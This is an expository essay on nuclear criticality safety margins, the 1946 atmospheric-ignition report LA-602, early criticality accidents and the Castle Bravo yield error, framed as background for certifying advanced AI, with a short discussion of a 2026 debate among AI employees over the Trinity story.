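# Quantitative safety margins and certification for advanced AI, compared with nuclear criticality analysis

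## What a nuclear criticality calculation certifies

Nuclear criticality safety is the branch of engineering that prevents accidental chain reactions in uranium and plutonium while people store, ship or process them. Before anyone moves a container, its practitioners can show by calculation that a given arrangement will not start a chain reaction, and how far it is from doing so. Whether anyone can show something similar for an advanced AI system depends a good deal on what the nuclear calculation establishes and how much experimental work supports it.

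### The multiplication factor

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split more nuclei, some are absorbed by other materials, and some escape through the surface of the assembly. The net result is the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), a US Department of Energy handbook, defines an assembly as subcritical when its neutron population falls from each generation to the next (k below 1), critical when it stays constant (k = 1), and supercritical when it rises (k above 1).

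Small differences in k matter because they compound. After n generations, the population has been multiplied by k to the power n. After a hundred generations, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about one if k is 0.935, but grow to more than half a million if k is 1.065. For any material or shape, the population stays constant only when k is exactly 1.

### Delayed neutrons and the first reactor

The neutron population in a supercritical assembly grows at a rate that depends on how long a generation lasts. Nearly all fission neutrons are prompt, released almost at the instant the nucleus splits. The decaying fragments emit the rest seconds later. *Nuclear fission* (2026), a review of the physics, puts this delayed share at about 0.65% for uranium-235. Without delayed neutrons, a reactor's power could change within milliseconds, far too fast for any mechanical control.

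The arithmetic is short. *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*, from the same DOE handbook, gives about 0.00005 seconds for a prompt generation and about 12.5 seconds for a delayed one. Weighting the two by their shares gives an average of

0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.08 seconds,

so fewer than one neutron in a hundred stretches the average generation some 1,600 times.

Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, shows the effect. Enrico Fermi's team built it from graphite and uranium and first ran it on 2 December 1942. Henry DeWolf Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gave its k as about 1.0006 with every neutron absorber removed. The neutron population then needs about 1,155 generations to double (ln 2 divided by 0.0006). If the average generation time includes delayed neutrons, doubling takes about a minute and a half.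 With prompt neutrons alone, it would take about six hundredths of a second on the handbook's figures, or perhaps a second in a graphite pile, where neutrons take longer to slow down. Growth was slower still closer to the critical point. Smyth reported that with one rod a centimetre past the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double.

Delayed neutrons help control a chain reaction only until k passes about 1.0065. Above that threshold, prompt neutrons alone can sustain growth. *Critical Assemblies* (2021), a history of early criticality experiments, describes how the neutron population then doubles in a small fraction of a second. A nuclear weapon has to operate in this region. Chicago Pile-1 went less than a tenth of the way from ordinary criticality to that threshold.

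The designers knew about delayed neutrons before they ran the pile. In a May 1942 report, the physicists Snell, Nedzel and Ibser described bombarding 106 pounds of uranium oxide with neutrons from a cyclotron, switching off the beam and photographing the counter's dials as the count died away. They found that 1.0 ± 0.2% of the neutrons came at least a hundredth of a second late. Smyth described a corresponding design rule, under which a typical operating pile should have a k of only 1.01 with all its controls out, and one control rod should change k by no more than 0.002. By the modern delayed-neutron figure for uranium-235, a k of 1.01 is above the prompt threshold. The single-rod limit still keeps a critical pile below that threshold, since pulling one rod would raise k to no more than 1.002.

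The predicted k for the pile was also too low, which is the dangerous direction for an error. DOE's *The First Reactor* (1982) recounts that physicists began measuring k for uranium in July 1941 without knowing whether they could get it above 1. By late 1942 they had tested small subcritical lattices and calculated the k each would have at infinite size, where no neutrons leak away. They got 1.07 for uranium metal and 1.04 and 1.03 for two arrangements of oxide. To predict the pile's k, they then had to average over the different lattices and correct for the pile's finite size. The pile reached criticality at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for, and Smyth concluded that the calculated factors had been too low.

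The team was safe because it did not rely on the prediction. It measured neutron activity as it added layers, divided the square of the pile's effective radius by that activity, and plotted the result against the number of layers. The line sloped down towards zero, and the layer at which it would reach zero was the critical layer. Well before that layer, the team inserted strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, and any one strip could keep the whole pile below critical.

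### From a computed k to a limit

Modern practice turns the same habits into a procedure. A storage rack or shipping cask must never go critical, so the analyst has to show that k stays below 1 by a margin. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, explains how to do this in its 2001 *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* and its 2025 *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote the 2025 document.

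The analyst first computes k, usually with a Monte Carlo code, a program that tracks simulated neutrons through random collisions and counts the neutrons they produce. Because the method samples at random, the computed k has its own statistical error, σ.

The analyst then runs the same code on critical experiments, which are laboratory assemblies that scientists have brought to a k of about 1 and described in detail in an international handbook. Since the true k is known, any difference between it and the calculated k is the code's error, and the average difference is the code's bias. A validation today may use from ten to several hundred experiments. A larger set is not always better, because experiments that share a batch of fuel or a laboratory can share a mistake.

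The treatment of bias is deliberately asymmetric. If the code returns an average k of 0.995 for assemblies whose true k is 1, it underestimates k by 0.005, and the limit comes down by that amount. If it returns 1.005, it errs on the safe side, but the NRC gives no credit for that, so the analyst sets the bias to zero.

Uncertainty in the bias comes off as well. The minimum standard in the 2001 guide is 95% confidence that at least 95% of comparable results lie above the line the analyst draws. To get there, the analyst multiplies the scatter in the data by a factor that falls from 2.911 with ten experiments to 2.065 with fifty. Where the scatter does not follow a bell curve, a cruder argument replaces the factor. With n experiments, the confidence that 95% of the population lies above the lowest result seen is

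1 − 0.95ⁿ.

Nineteen experiments give 62% confidence, and 59 are needed to reach 95%. If confidence is below 90% but above 40%, the analyst must subtract a penalty of 0.01 to 0.05 from the limit. At 40% or less, the analyst must find more data.

The next subtraction is the administrative margin, a fixed allowance for anything the statistical analysis doesn't cover. The NRC guide sets a minimum of 0.02 and bases the margin's size on how much k changes with the parameters operators control. If a half-inch error in a container's dimensions would shift k by 0.01, and anyone would notice such an error, 0.02 is defensible. Where safety depends on staff following procedures, the margin may have to be larger.

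Put together, the limit is

1 + bias − uncertainty in the bias − administrative margin − allowance for extrapolation.

If the bias is −0.005, the uncertainty is 0.010 and the margin is 0.05, with no extrapolation, the limit is 1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.05 = 0.935. The computed k plus twice its statistical error, σ, must be below that limit in normal operation and in every credible abnormal condition. With a σ of 0.001, a computed k of 0.930 passes because the total is 0.932, while 0.934 fails because the total is 0.936, although the system is almost certainly subcritical. Of the 0.065 between the limit and 1, only 0.015 comes from the code's measured performance, and the other 0.05 is engineering judgement.

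All of this holds only for systems that resemble the benchmarks in their fissile material, neutron absorbers, geometry and neutron energy. Going 5 to 10% beyond the tested range of a parameter already counts as a large extrapolation and requires extra margin. The validation also covers only one version of the code, with one set of nuclear data, on one combination of hardware and operating system. A new version of the code always needs a new validation. The Oak Ridge analysts write in the NRC's 2025 document that extra margin cannot make up for a poorly characterized system or an inaccurate calculation.

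Even this field has few critical experiments to use as benchmarks for spent fuel, which contains plutonium and fission products that fresh fuel lacks. In the 1980s, French scientists tested 156 configurations of rods that imitated the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel but contained no fission products. Some analysts have proposed using records from commercial reactors instead. Those reactors were certainly critical, but nobody measured the local temperatures and densities inside them, so it is hard to determine what k a simplified model should give. As of its 2025 document, the NRC had approved no licence that relied mainly on such records.

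A new experiment costs $425,000 to $2.1 million and takes 24 to 54 months, according to notes from an NRC meeting. NRC staff at the meeting stressed how little information exists for uranium enriched to between 5% and 19.75%. When close benchmarks are missing, analysts must convince the regulator that they understand the limitations of their models, and they often have to accept a lower limit as well (Perfetti and Rearden, 2019).

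### Double contingency

A calculation covers only the conditions the analyst entered, so somebody still has to make sure that the plant stays within them. The main American standard for fissile material outside reactors is ANSI/ANS-8.1, which the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes. According to ANS's reply to a user's inquiry (ANS, 2026), the standard currently requires that the entire process stay subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions. It also recommends the double contingency principle, under which an accident should be possible only after "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions."

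DOE's *Process Analysis* (2007) describes the intent as controlling two independent process parameters. A plant might control both the mass of uranium in a vessel and the water around it, since water slows neutrons and makes further fissions more likely. Overfilling or flooding alone must then leave the vessel subcritical.

The "independent" requirement is hard to apply. *An Overview of the 2014 Revision of ANSI/ANS-8.1-2014*, an Oak Ridge paper, notes that a single abnormal condition can upset several process conditions at once. For example, one fire could cause two changes by setting off the sprinklers and bringing down the rack that holds the containers apart. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The "unlikely" requirement can also be misapplied. The NRC's *NMSS-0021* records that inspectors at the gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium, found that staff had counted "unlikely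 events" as one of the two contingencies without putting in place any control that made them unlikely.

The standard also leaves "credible" undefined, ANS confirms, and relies on the judgement of safety staff and supervisors, so the list of abnormal conditions can differ from one site to the next. The demand for two contingencies depends on how much harm an accident could do. Criticality accidents can kill people nearby, but behind heavy shielding they have mostly caused disruption and expense. A companion standard allows a process that a single unlikely change could make critical, provided that shielding and confinement limit the dose to 10 rem for anyone outside the shielded area and to half a rem beyond the restricted area.

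### What the certificate rests on

Take the uranium away, and the procedure rests on five requirements.

1. A measurable quantity. Fermi's counters tracked the pile's approach to k = 1 while it was still safely below.
2. A known threshold. The value 1 follows from the definition of k, so nobody had to find it by having an accident.
3. A model validated by experiment. Analysts know how far their codes err because they have tried them on systems whose k they already knew. The Manhattan Project's physicists had no such rehearsal for their other famous safety calculation, of 1942 to 1946, that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.
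4. A margin for error, sized partly by statistics and partly by judgement.
5. Barriers that fail independently, because the plant may not stay within the conditions that the analyst assumed.

Meeting the third requirement depends a lot on luck. Delayed neutrons make the crossing slow, so scientists can take an assembly to the threshold, hold it there and bring it back. They have done so thousands of times. Few hazards can be tested so easily at the threshold, and without those experiments scientists could only guess the bias in the formula.

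The resulting safety margin, 0.065 in the worked example, is a distance in k and does not give the probability of an accident. The 95% in the statistics is the level of confidence about the code's error on similar systems, and doubling the margin would not halve any accident rate. Equal margins in k can also correspond to different margins in physical parameters such as mass or spacing. The NRC uses separate terms for these two kinds of margin in guidance printed in the Federal Register (2006). A margin of 0.05 in k might correspond to many kilograms of uranium in one vessel and a few centimetres of water around another.

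Estimating the probability of harm requires information that a criticality calculation does not provide, such as how often operators overfill vessels and how often pipes leak. American law treats that probability separately. NRC staff guidance lists three requirements: processes must be subcritical under normal and abnormal conditions, accidents with severe consequences must be highly unlikely, and the designs of new facilities must follow the double contingency principle. A calculation that k stays under the limit in every listed condition does not show how likely an unlisted condition is.

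A certificate is a formal finding, by someone other than the builder, that a system meets a stated requirement. The NRC guide therefore calls for a validation report detailed enough for outsiders to reproduce its results. The finding covers only the operation and conditions analyzed, and ANS notes that its standard cannot by itself establish safe processes "in an absolute sense". A store correctly certified at a k of 0.93 could still go critical if someone brought in a vessel that the analyst hadn't considered.

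## The calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air. Like a criticality calculation, theirs compared production with loss and placed the danger point where the two are equal. But Fermi's team could approach its threshold gradually, taking measurements along the way, which was impossible with the atmosphere.

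### From Teller's question to the Trinity test

The worry was about fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse readily only at very high temperatures, which a fission bomb seemed able to produce. In July 1942 a small group of theorists met in Berkeley and discussed, among other things, using a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller asked what the same heat would do to the nitrogen in the air.

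J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the question with Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory. Compton later recalled that they had agreed more experiments were needed to rule out the danger (*Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

Bethe was quicker to dismiss the idea. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, transcribes a 1991 interview in which Bethe remembered working on the problem and finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, he said he had never believed in the danger and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. In an account by a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe came back after an hour and pronounced it "rubbish". These are all late recollections, but they agree that Bethe had a rough answer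 in 1942, well before there was a bomb to test.

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the detailed work to Konopinski, and the two apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. The project's official history, written after the war, records the main result of this early period. The physicists assumed that nitrogen nuclei always reacted in the most energetic way and as often as theory allowed. Even so, they found that air would lose energy faster than it produced it at any temperature. At a temperature of 3 million electronvolts (MeV), or about 35 billion degrees, losses exceeded production by a factor of 60. The deuterium reaction would start at about a hundredth of that temperature, and the fission bomb would be cooler still.

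The team had a numerical argument before the test, but no measurement of how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse. For that reason, Wiescher and Langanke conclude that ignition "could not be deemed impossible". Teller came close to conceding this in October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that a hydrogen bomb would not ignite the air. He said the risk had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was trying to make the hydrogen bomb look safe by comparison, so his remark is weak evidence of how worried anyone had been in July.

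The test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would set fire to the atmosphere. Bethe told Horgan that he worried only that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, might fail and leave them with a fizzle. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw a flash so much longer than he expected that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

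*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), the report that people now cite as the proof, is by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, so nobody at Trinity had read it, though it probably follows much the same logic as the wartime work. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate, had warned that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea, and that the argument for taking even a slight risk of this kind looked very weak to an outsider. Given the timing, his letter is a plausible reason for the report, but no known document connects the two.

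### Energy gained against energy lost

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller first had to decide which reaction was most likely to ignite the atmosphere. They focused on fusion between nitrogen nuclei, because nitrogen is the main constituent of air and its nuclei are much less stable than those of oxygen. Two nitrogen nuclei can rearrange into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 MeV. The products heat the surrounding air, and if the heat makes enough further nuclei fuse, the burning spreads.

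Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would react, so they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, although several possible outcomes release less. For the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, they took 2 barns, where a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. That is roughly the geometric size of the nuclei, so they were in effect assuming that any two that touch will fuse. Similarly, when a computer code errs on the safe side, criticality analysts do not relax the safety limit to compensate.

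With those inputs, the energy gained per nitrogen nucleus per second is

½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV.

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, and v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The factor of one half appears because each reaction consumes two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, v is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, and the gain is about 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond.

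The loss comes from electrons. At these temperatures air is a plasma, in which electrons move freely among the nuclei. The nuclei exchange energy quickly with each other and more slowly with the electrons, which are thousands of times lighter. Whenever an electron swerves past a nucleus it emits an X-ray, a process called bremsstrahlung, or braking radiation. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region.

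The three physicists fixed a temperature for the nuclei and found the electron temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it. The electrons are much cooler than the nuclei. From the electron temperature, the physicists calculated the radiation and then the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which the report calls the "safety factor".

The air would burn if the safety factor fell below 1. At low temperatures the factor is in the thousands, because slow nuclei rarely overcome their mutual repulsion. It falls quickly as the temperature rises, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. The abstract, reprinted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, calls this the "only disquieting feature" of the result. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) describes the safety factor as large,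 which is true at the temperatures a bomb can produce but not at 10 MeV.

A safety factor of 1.6 means that the air regains about 63% of the energy it loses. That appears to leave a larger margin than the limit of 0.935 on k in the worked example for a storage rack, but analysts set the rack's limit after comparing their code with real critical assemblies. No such comparison supports the factor of 1.6, and how reassuring it is depends on whether the assumed inputs really were the worst possible.

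The result depended mostly on the 2-barn cross section. Geometric size is a much better upper limit on the cross section for two heavy, fast nuclei that repel each other than for slow neutrons, which some nuclei absorb with cross sections of thousands of barns. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so the cross section would have had to exceed 3.2 barns to bring the ratio below 1 at 10 MeV.

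The report also considers other ways the fire could spread. An explosion over the ocean would raise clouds of steam, full of hydrogen nuclei that could react with nitrogen. But a hydrogen nucleus is a smaller target, about 1 barn at most, so the three physicists judged that these reactions could not add much. The products of the first fusions might also strike fresh nitrogen. The physicists had some data on neutrons and alpha particles striking nitrogen, and the cross sections peaked at only about an eighth of a barn.

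### Heating enough air

The factor of 1.6 applies to air that is already at 10 MeV. The report separately estimates how much air a bomb would have to heat to that temperature. If the hot region is too small, the alpha particles escape before passing on their energy, and the reaction dies out. At 10 MeV an alpha particle would travel about 57 metres before doing so, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller took a sphere of air of that radius as the smallest that could sustain a reaction.

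Such a sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Each needs an average of 15 MeV (three halves of the temperature), so heating the nuclei alone takes 6 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of uranium yields about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus in it splits. To heat both the nuclei and the electrons, the bomb would have to fission about 1.5 million kilograms of material. In practice, at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would go into heating the air in this way, which raises the requirement to 150 million kilograms. The Trinity bomb, with a yield of about 20 kilotons, fissioned little more than one kilogram.

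"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" treats hydrogen bombs as a greater concern than fission bombs because burning deuterium wastes less energy as radiation. Even so, a hydrogen bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to ignite the atmosphere. The required size also depends on what the reaction produces. If nitrogen turned mainly into carbon and oxygen, those heavier fragments would stop within about 7 metres, and a sphere several hundred times smaller in volume would be enough. But that reaction also releases less energy, so the ratio of energy loss to gain would be higher. The assumption that weakens one part of the argument therefore strengthens another, which is useful in a safety argument, although both parts rely on the same physics and the same three authors.

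The last protection gets stronger as the hot region grows. X-rays simply escape from a small region, but in a large one they are likely to hit electrons on the way out. At these temperatures, they take energy from those electrons through a form of Compton scattering. The three physicists had left this effect out of the calculation that gave 1.6. When they included it, they concluded that the extra energy loss would put out a spreading reaction over a distance much shorter than the depth of the atmosphere.

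The abstract accordingly calls a chain reaction in air "impossible", but at the end of the report the three physicists say only that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and even less likely that it would spread without limit. They leave open a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way they had not modelled. They warn that even a fire that died within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument is complicated and lacks good experimental foundations, they call further work "highly desirable".

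### Measurements after the fact

Oak Ridge National Laboratory took up some of that work in the early 1950s, building an accelerator to measure fusion between nitrogen nuclei and between other nuclei of similar size. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the numbers mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured cross sections were smaller than the assumed geometric one, and later measurements suggest that the true value never exceeds 1 barn. Putting 1 barn into the 1946 calculation would double the lowest safety factor, to 3.2.

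Wiescher and Langanke also write that the fear of ignition persisted throughout the American test programme. The record contains little other evidence of this, but Oak Ridge probably would not have built an accelerator to settle the question if everyone had considered it closed. Oak Ridge checked the most doubtful input to the calculation. It could not test the whole calculation, as a critical experiment does for a neutron code, because that would have required heating a large volume of air to 10 MeV.

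Larger bombs provided a cruder check. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and the atmosphere did not ignite. Neutrons from nuclear tests did, however, turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, whose share in the atmosphere had doubled by the 1960s. LA-602 had not considered this reaction. The reaction cannot sustain itself, so it does not undermine the report's conclusion, but the 1946 list of reactions between a bomb and the air was incomplete.

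In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and asked for a new calculation on modern computers. The US Department of Energy consulted Roger Batzel, director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore. In his reply, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Batzel dismissed most of Dudley's physics and reported that very conservative calculations ruled out igniting either the air or the sea.

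Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a fuller treatment in 1979. They worked out what conditions a self-spreading nuclear reaction would require. Nitrogen could not sustain one. An ocean could, if it held twenty times as much deuterium as the real one and if someone set off the reaction with a 20-million-megaton explosion, 400,000 times the yield of the 1961 Soviet bomb. This result is more informative than a bare safety factor because it shows how far real conditions are from dangerous ones in physical quantities, the ocean's deuterium content and the energy of the explosion.

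### "Three in one million"

Many retellings of this story include a probability, which comes from an article the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for *The American Weekly* in 1959 after talking to Compton. According to the passage that Inside Science reproduces, Compton said he would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporizing the earth above "approximately three in one million". Buck added that the calculated figure was slightly lower, so the project continued.

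In Buck's account, three in a million is a risk threshold, a stated probability of harm above which an activity may not proceed. She gave no number for the result of the calculation beyond "slightly less". Later writers confused the threshold with the result. Dudley cited the figure in 1975 as the estimated probability. An addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The story has lasted nevertheless, and the physicist Max Tegmark has named a proposed measure of AI risk after Compton.

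No calculation that could have produced such a number has been found. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had not seen the Los Alamos work. In 1976 Bethe replied to Dudley that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have yielded the figure, and thought that LA-602 had refuted the danger fairly definitively.

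Bethe's statement is about a physical bound. If nitrogen nuclei fuse no more often than their size allows, and if hot electrons radiate as theory predicts, then air loses energy faster than it gains it. The outcome does not depend on chance. Exploding a million bombs under the same conditions would give the same result every time, so three in a million cannot be the fraction of explosions that would ignite the atmosphere.

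A degree of belief is a different kind of quantity. It measures how confident a well-informed person should be that the bound holds, given what was known at the time. The physicists of July 1945 had never measured the key cross section, and they could have overlooked a reaction or made a slip in the algebra. The general name for this is model error, the possibility that the theory or argument behind a calculated risk is itself wrong. If a sound argument rules ignition out completely, all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is unsound:

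P(ignition) = P(the argument is flawed) × P(ignition, if it is flawed).

Suppose a physicist had put the chance that the argument was flawed at one in a thousand, and the chance that the danger was real if it was flawed also at one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, close to Compton's threshold. Both inputs are invented, and there is no record that anyone on the project wrote down such numbers. But the example shows that a figure of that size can make sense as a degree of belief, even though no energy balance could produce it.

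The safety factor supplies neither of those inputs. A factor of 60 leaves more room than 1.6 for an error in the cross section, so it should make a physicist more confident, but it gives no protection against a reaction left out of the calculation. Weapon designers at Los Alamos made that kind of error with the Castle Bravo bomb, which far exceeded its predicted yield in 1954. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller seem to have understood the difference, since after calculating that energy losses would always exceed gains, they added a page of reservations about the calculation.

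### The argument over Trinity in 2026

The episode came up again in July 2026, when employees of AI companies signed a public statement about slowing AI development. One signatory, OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao, wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and ran the test anyway (*Pacing the Frontier*, copy by akrolsmir, 2026). He feared that competition with China would lead AI developers to take similarly excessive risks.

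A writer on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, worked through the physics of LA-602 in a reply and called this version of the story false. According to the reply, Teller raised an alarm, and his colleagues did the calculation and ruled out the idea before anyone tested a bomb. The writer put the probability of doom at zero "with reasonable certainty".

The reply is right about the physics. The feared fuel was nitrogen, and LA-602 set oxygen aside because its nuclei are too stable. The reply is also right about what the physicists believed by 1945. Zhao's description fits Oppenheimer in the summer of 1942, when he thought the danger serious enough to take to Compton in person, but not Bethe at Trinity, who was worried about a fizzle. If Buck reported Compton correctly, at least one of the project's leaders had in mind a level of risk at which he would have stopped.

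The reply's timeline is weaker. Most of its numbers, including the 1.6 and the comparison with a 57-metre sphere, come from a report finished a year after the test. There was a wartime version, and its factor of 60 at 3 MeV was reassuring, but it relied on a cross section that nobody had measured. "Zero with reasonable certainty" also confuses the bound, which is zero, with the confidence in it, which was high but had limits stated in the report.

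Zhao also has a point about procedure. The people who judged the bomb safe were also building it. Compton, whom Oppenheimer had consulted as his superior, apparently never saw Bethe's calculation. Nobody outside the project checked the argument before the test, so it was never certified the way a storage rack is, and the war left little time to arrange that. Later measurements showed that the physicists had been right by a wide margin, but they did not have those measurements when they went ahead. Zhao's larger worry, that a race will push developers into risks they would otherwise refuse, does not depend on the Trinity story, and the reply hardly addresses it.

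## Nuclear calculations and practices that failed, 1945 to 1954

The physicists who ruled out atmospheric ignition were right. But in the decade after Trinity, two Los Alamos scientists died because of failures of procedure in experiments whose physics they understood well. The laboratory then exploded a bomb more than twice as powerful as predicted, because its designers' calculation was faulty.

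### The accidents of 1945 and 1946

On the evening of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide blocks around a 6.2-kilogram sphere of plutonium. The blocks reflected escaping neutrons back into the metal, so each one brought k closer to 1. He saw from his counters that the next block would take the assembly past critical. As he drew the block back, he dropped it onto the stack. He pushed it off at once, but he had already received a radiation dose that killed him the following month.

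Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same sphere. The reflector was a pair of beryllium shells, and Slotin used the blade of a screwdriver to keep the upper one from closing. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin died nine days later from the resulting burst of radiation, which also irradiated the seven other people in the room.

Both men could measure k and knew the threshold. They also knew that plutonium leaves less room for error than uranium, because its delayed neutrons slow the reaction's growth only until k is about 0.2% above critical. But they had no second barrier, so a single slip of the hand was enough to cause each accident. The double contingency principle would later forbid setups in which one error could cause a criticality accident.

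Los Alamos responded by moving people away from the experiments. Hugh Paxton, a veteran of its critical-experiment site, recalled several accidental bursts there in his foreword to *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000). The person at the controls exclaimed "a disaster!" during the first, but nobody was hurt in any of them because the operators were a quarter of a mile away.

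### Sixty accidents

McLaughlin and colleagues, a team of American and Russian specialists, describe 60 criticality accidents, 38 of which happened in critical experiments or research reactors, including Daghlian's and Slotin's. The other 22 happened in plants that processed uranium or plutonium, where nobody intended to come near criticality. The plant accidents killed nine people, and three survivors had limbs amputated. All but one of the plant accidents involved liquids, which can flow into a vessel of the wrong shape or gather where nobody expects them.

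One of the earliest criticality accidents took place at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, on 15 March 1953. Mayak kept plutonium solution in small steel vessels, each with a limit of 500 grams of plutonium. Certain vessels were supposed to stay empty to reduce the number of neutrons passing between the others. Staff were ignoring both rules. Two operators transferred the contents of two vessels, containing 624 grams of plutonium, into a third that the log showed as empty. It already held another 224 grams, and the combined solution went critical. The solution foamed, and one operator felt the vessel grow hot. The plant had no criticality alarm and had not trained its operators in criticality, so they sent the solution back to the original vessels. It stayed subcritical during the transfer only because the burst had thrown some of it into a vacuum trap.

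In December 1965 an operator at the same plant telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726 but received the figure for batch 1826, which was about 138 times lower. The next day about 2.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium went into a vessel with a limit of 0.3 kilograms. The chain reaction flared up eleven times before an engineer stopped it by dropping in a ball of cadmium foil.

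Nobody had miscalculated the limits in either case. McLaughlin and colleagues found that all 22 process accidents had more than one cause, and that human error was the dominant one. They attributed none to equipment failure alone, and none to a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst. This is good evidence that the calculations were reliable, but it is weaker than it looks because some early plants relied on very little analysis. At Mayak in 1953, for example, one physicist handled criticality safety alongside other duties.

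Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were each having about one process accident a year. After the mid-1960s the rate fell to roughly one every ten years. McLaughlin and colleagues credit specialist staff, written standards, better data and vessels too narrow for a chain reaction. By 1968 the Soviet plants had replaced more than 95% of their older vessels with these narrow ones. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), the last American accident was in 1978 and the last reported anywhere was in 1999. The neutron physics was the same throughout, so a calculated margin in k could not have predicted either the early accident rate or its tenfold fall.

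### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new hydrogen bomb design at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, code-named Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five to six megatons, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* as six to seven, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) as four to eight.

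The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron splits a lithium-6 nucleus, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. Only about 40% of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly treated as inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 too, which yields tritium and leaves a neutron free to split more lithium-6.

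If that is what happened, no margin on the known reactions would have reliably protected against the error. If the designers had followed the ignition report and exaggerated every uncertain rate, say by a factor of three, a reaction missing from their model would still have had a rate of zero. The predicted yield would have risen by an amount that depended only on the reactions they knew about, and that increase would have covered the missing reaction only by luck.

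The explanation is plausible, because measurements of lithium-7 were poor at the time. One of the first papers on the reaction appeared on the day of the test, with an estimated cross section of 50 millibarns for one route to tritium. By July, Los Alamos had raised its estimate for tritium production to 325 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302.

The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that Los Alamos ran the problem on modern codes and found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. They asked the weapons laboratory at Livermore to check, and it got similar results with its codes. They publish no figures from either calculation, but agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than a story people have mostly repeated from one another. Bates and Chadwick suspect some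 other fault in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations relating the pressure, density and temperature of the bomb's materials, and think the real reason may never be known.

Bravo is still an example of model error. The designers' model underestimated the yield by a factor of two or more, and seventy years later nobody can say for certain which part of the model was at fault. The explanation that they forgot a lithium-7 reaction is doubtful, although Los Alamos's own internal documents had repeated it.

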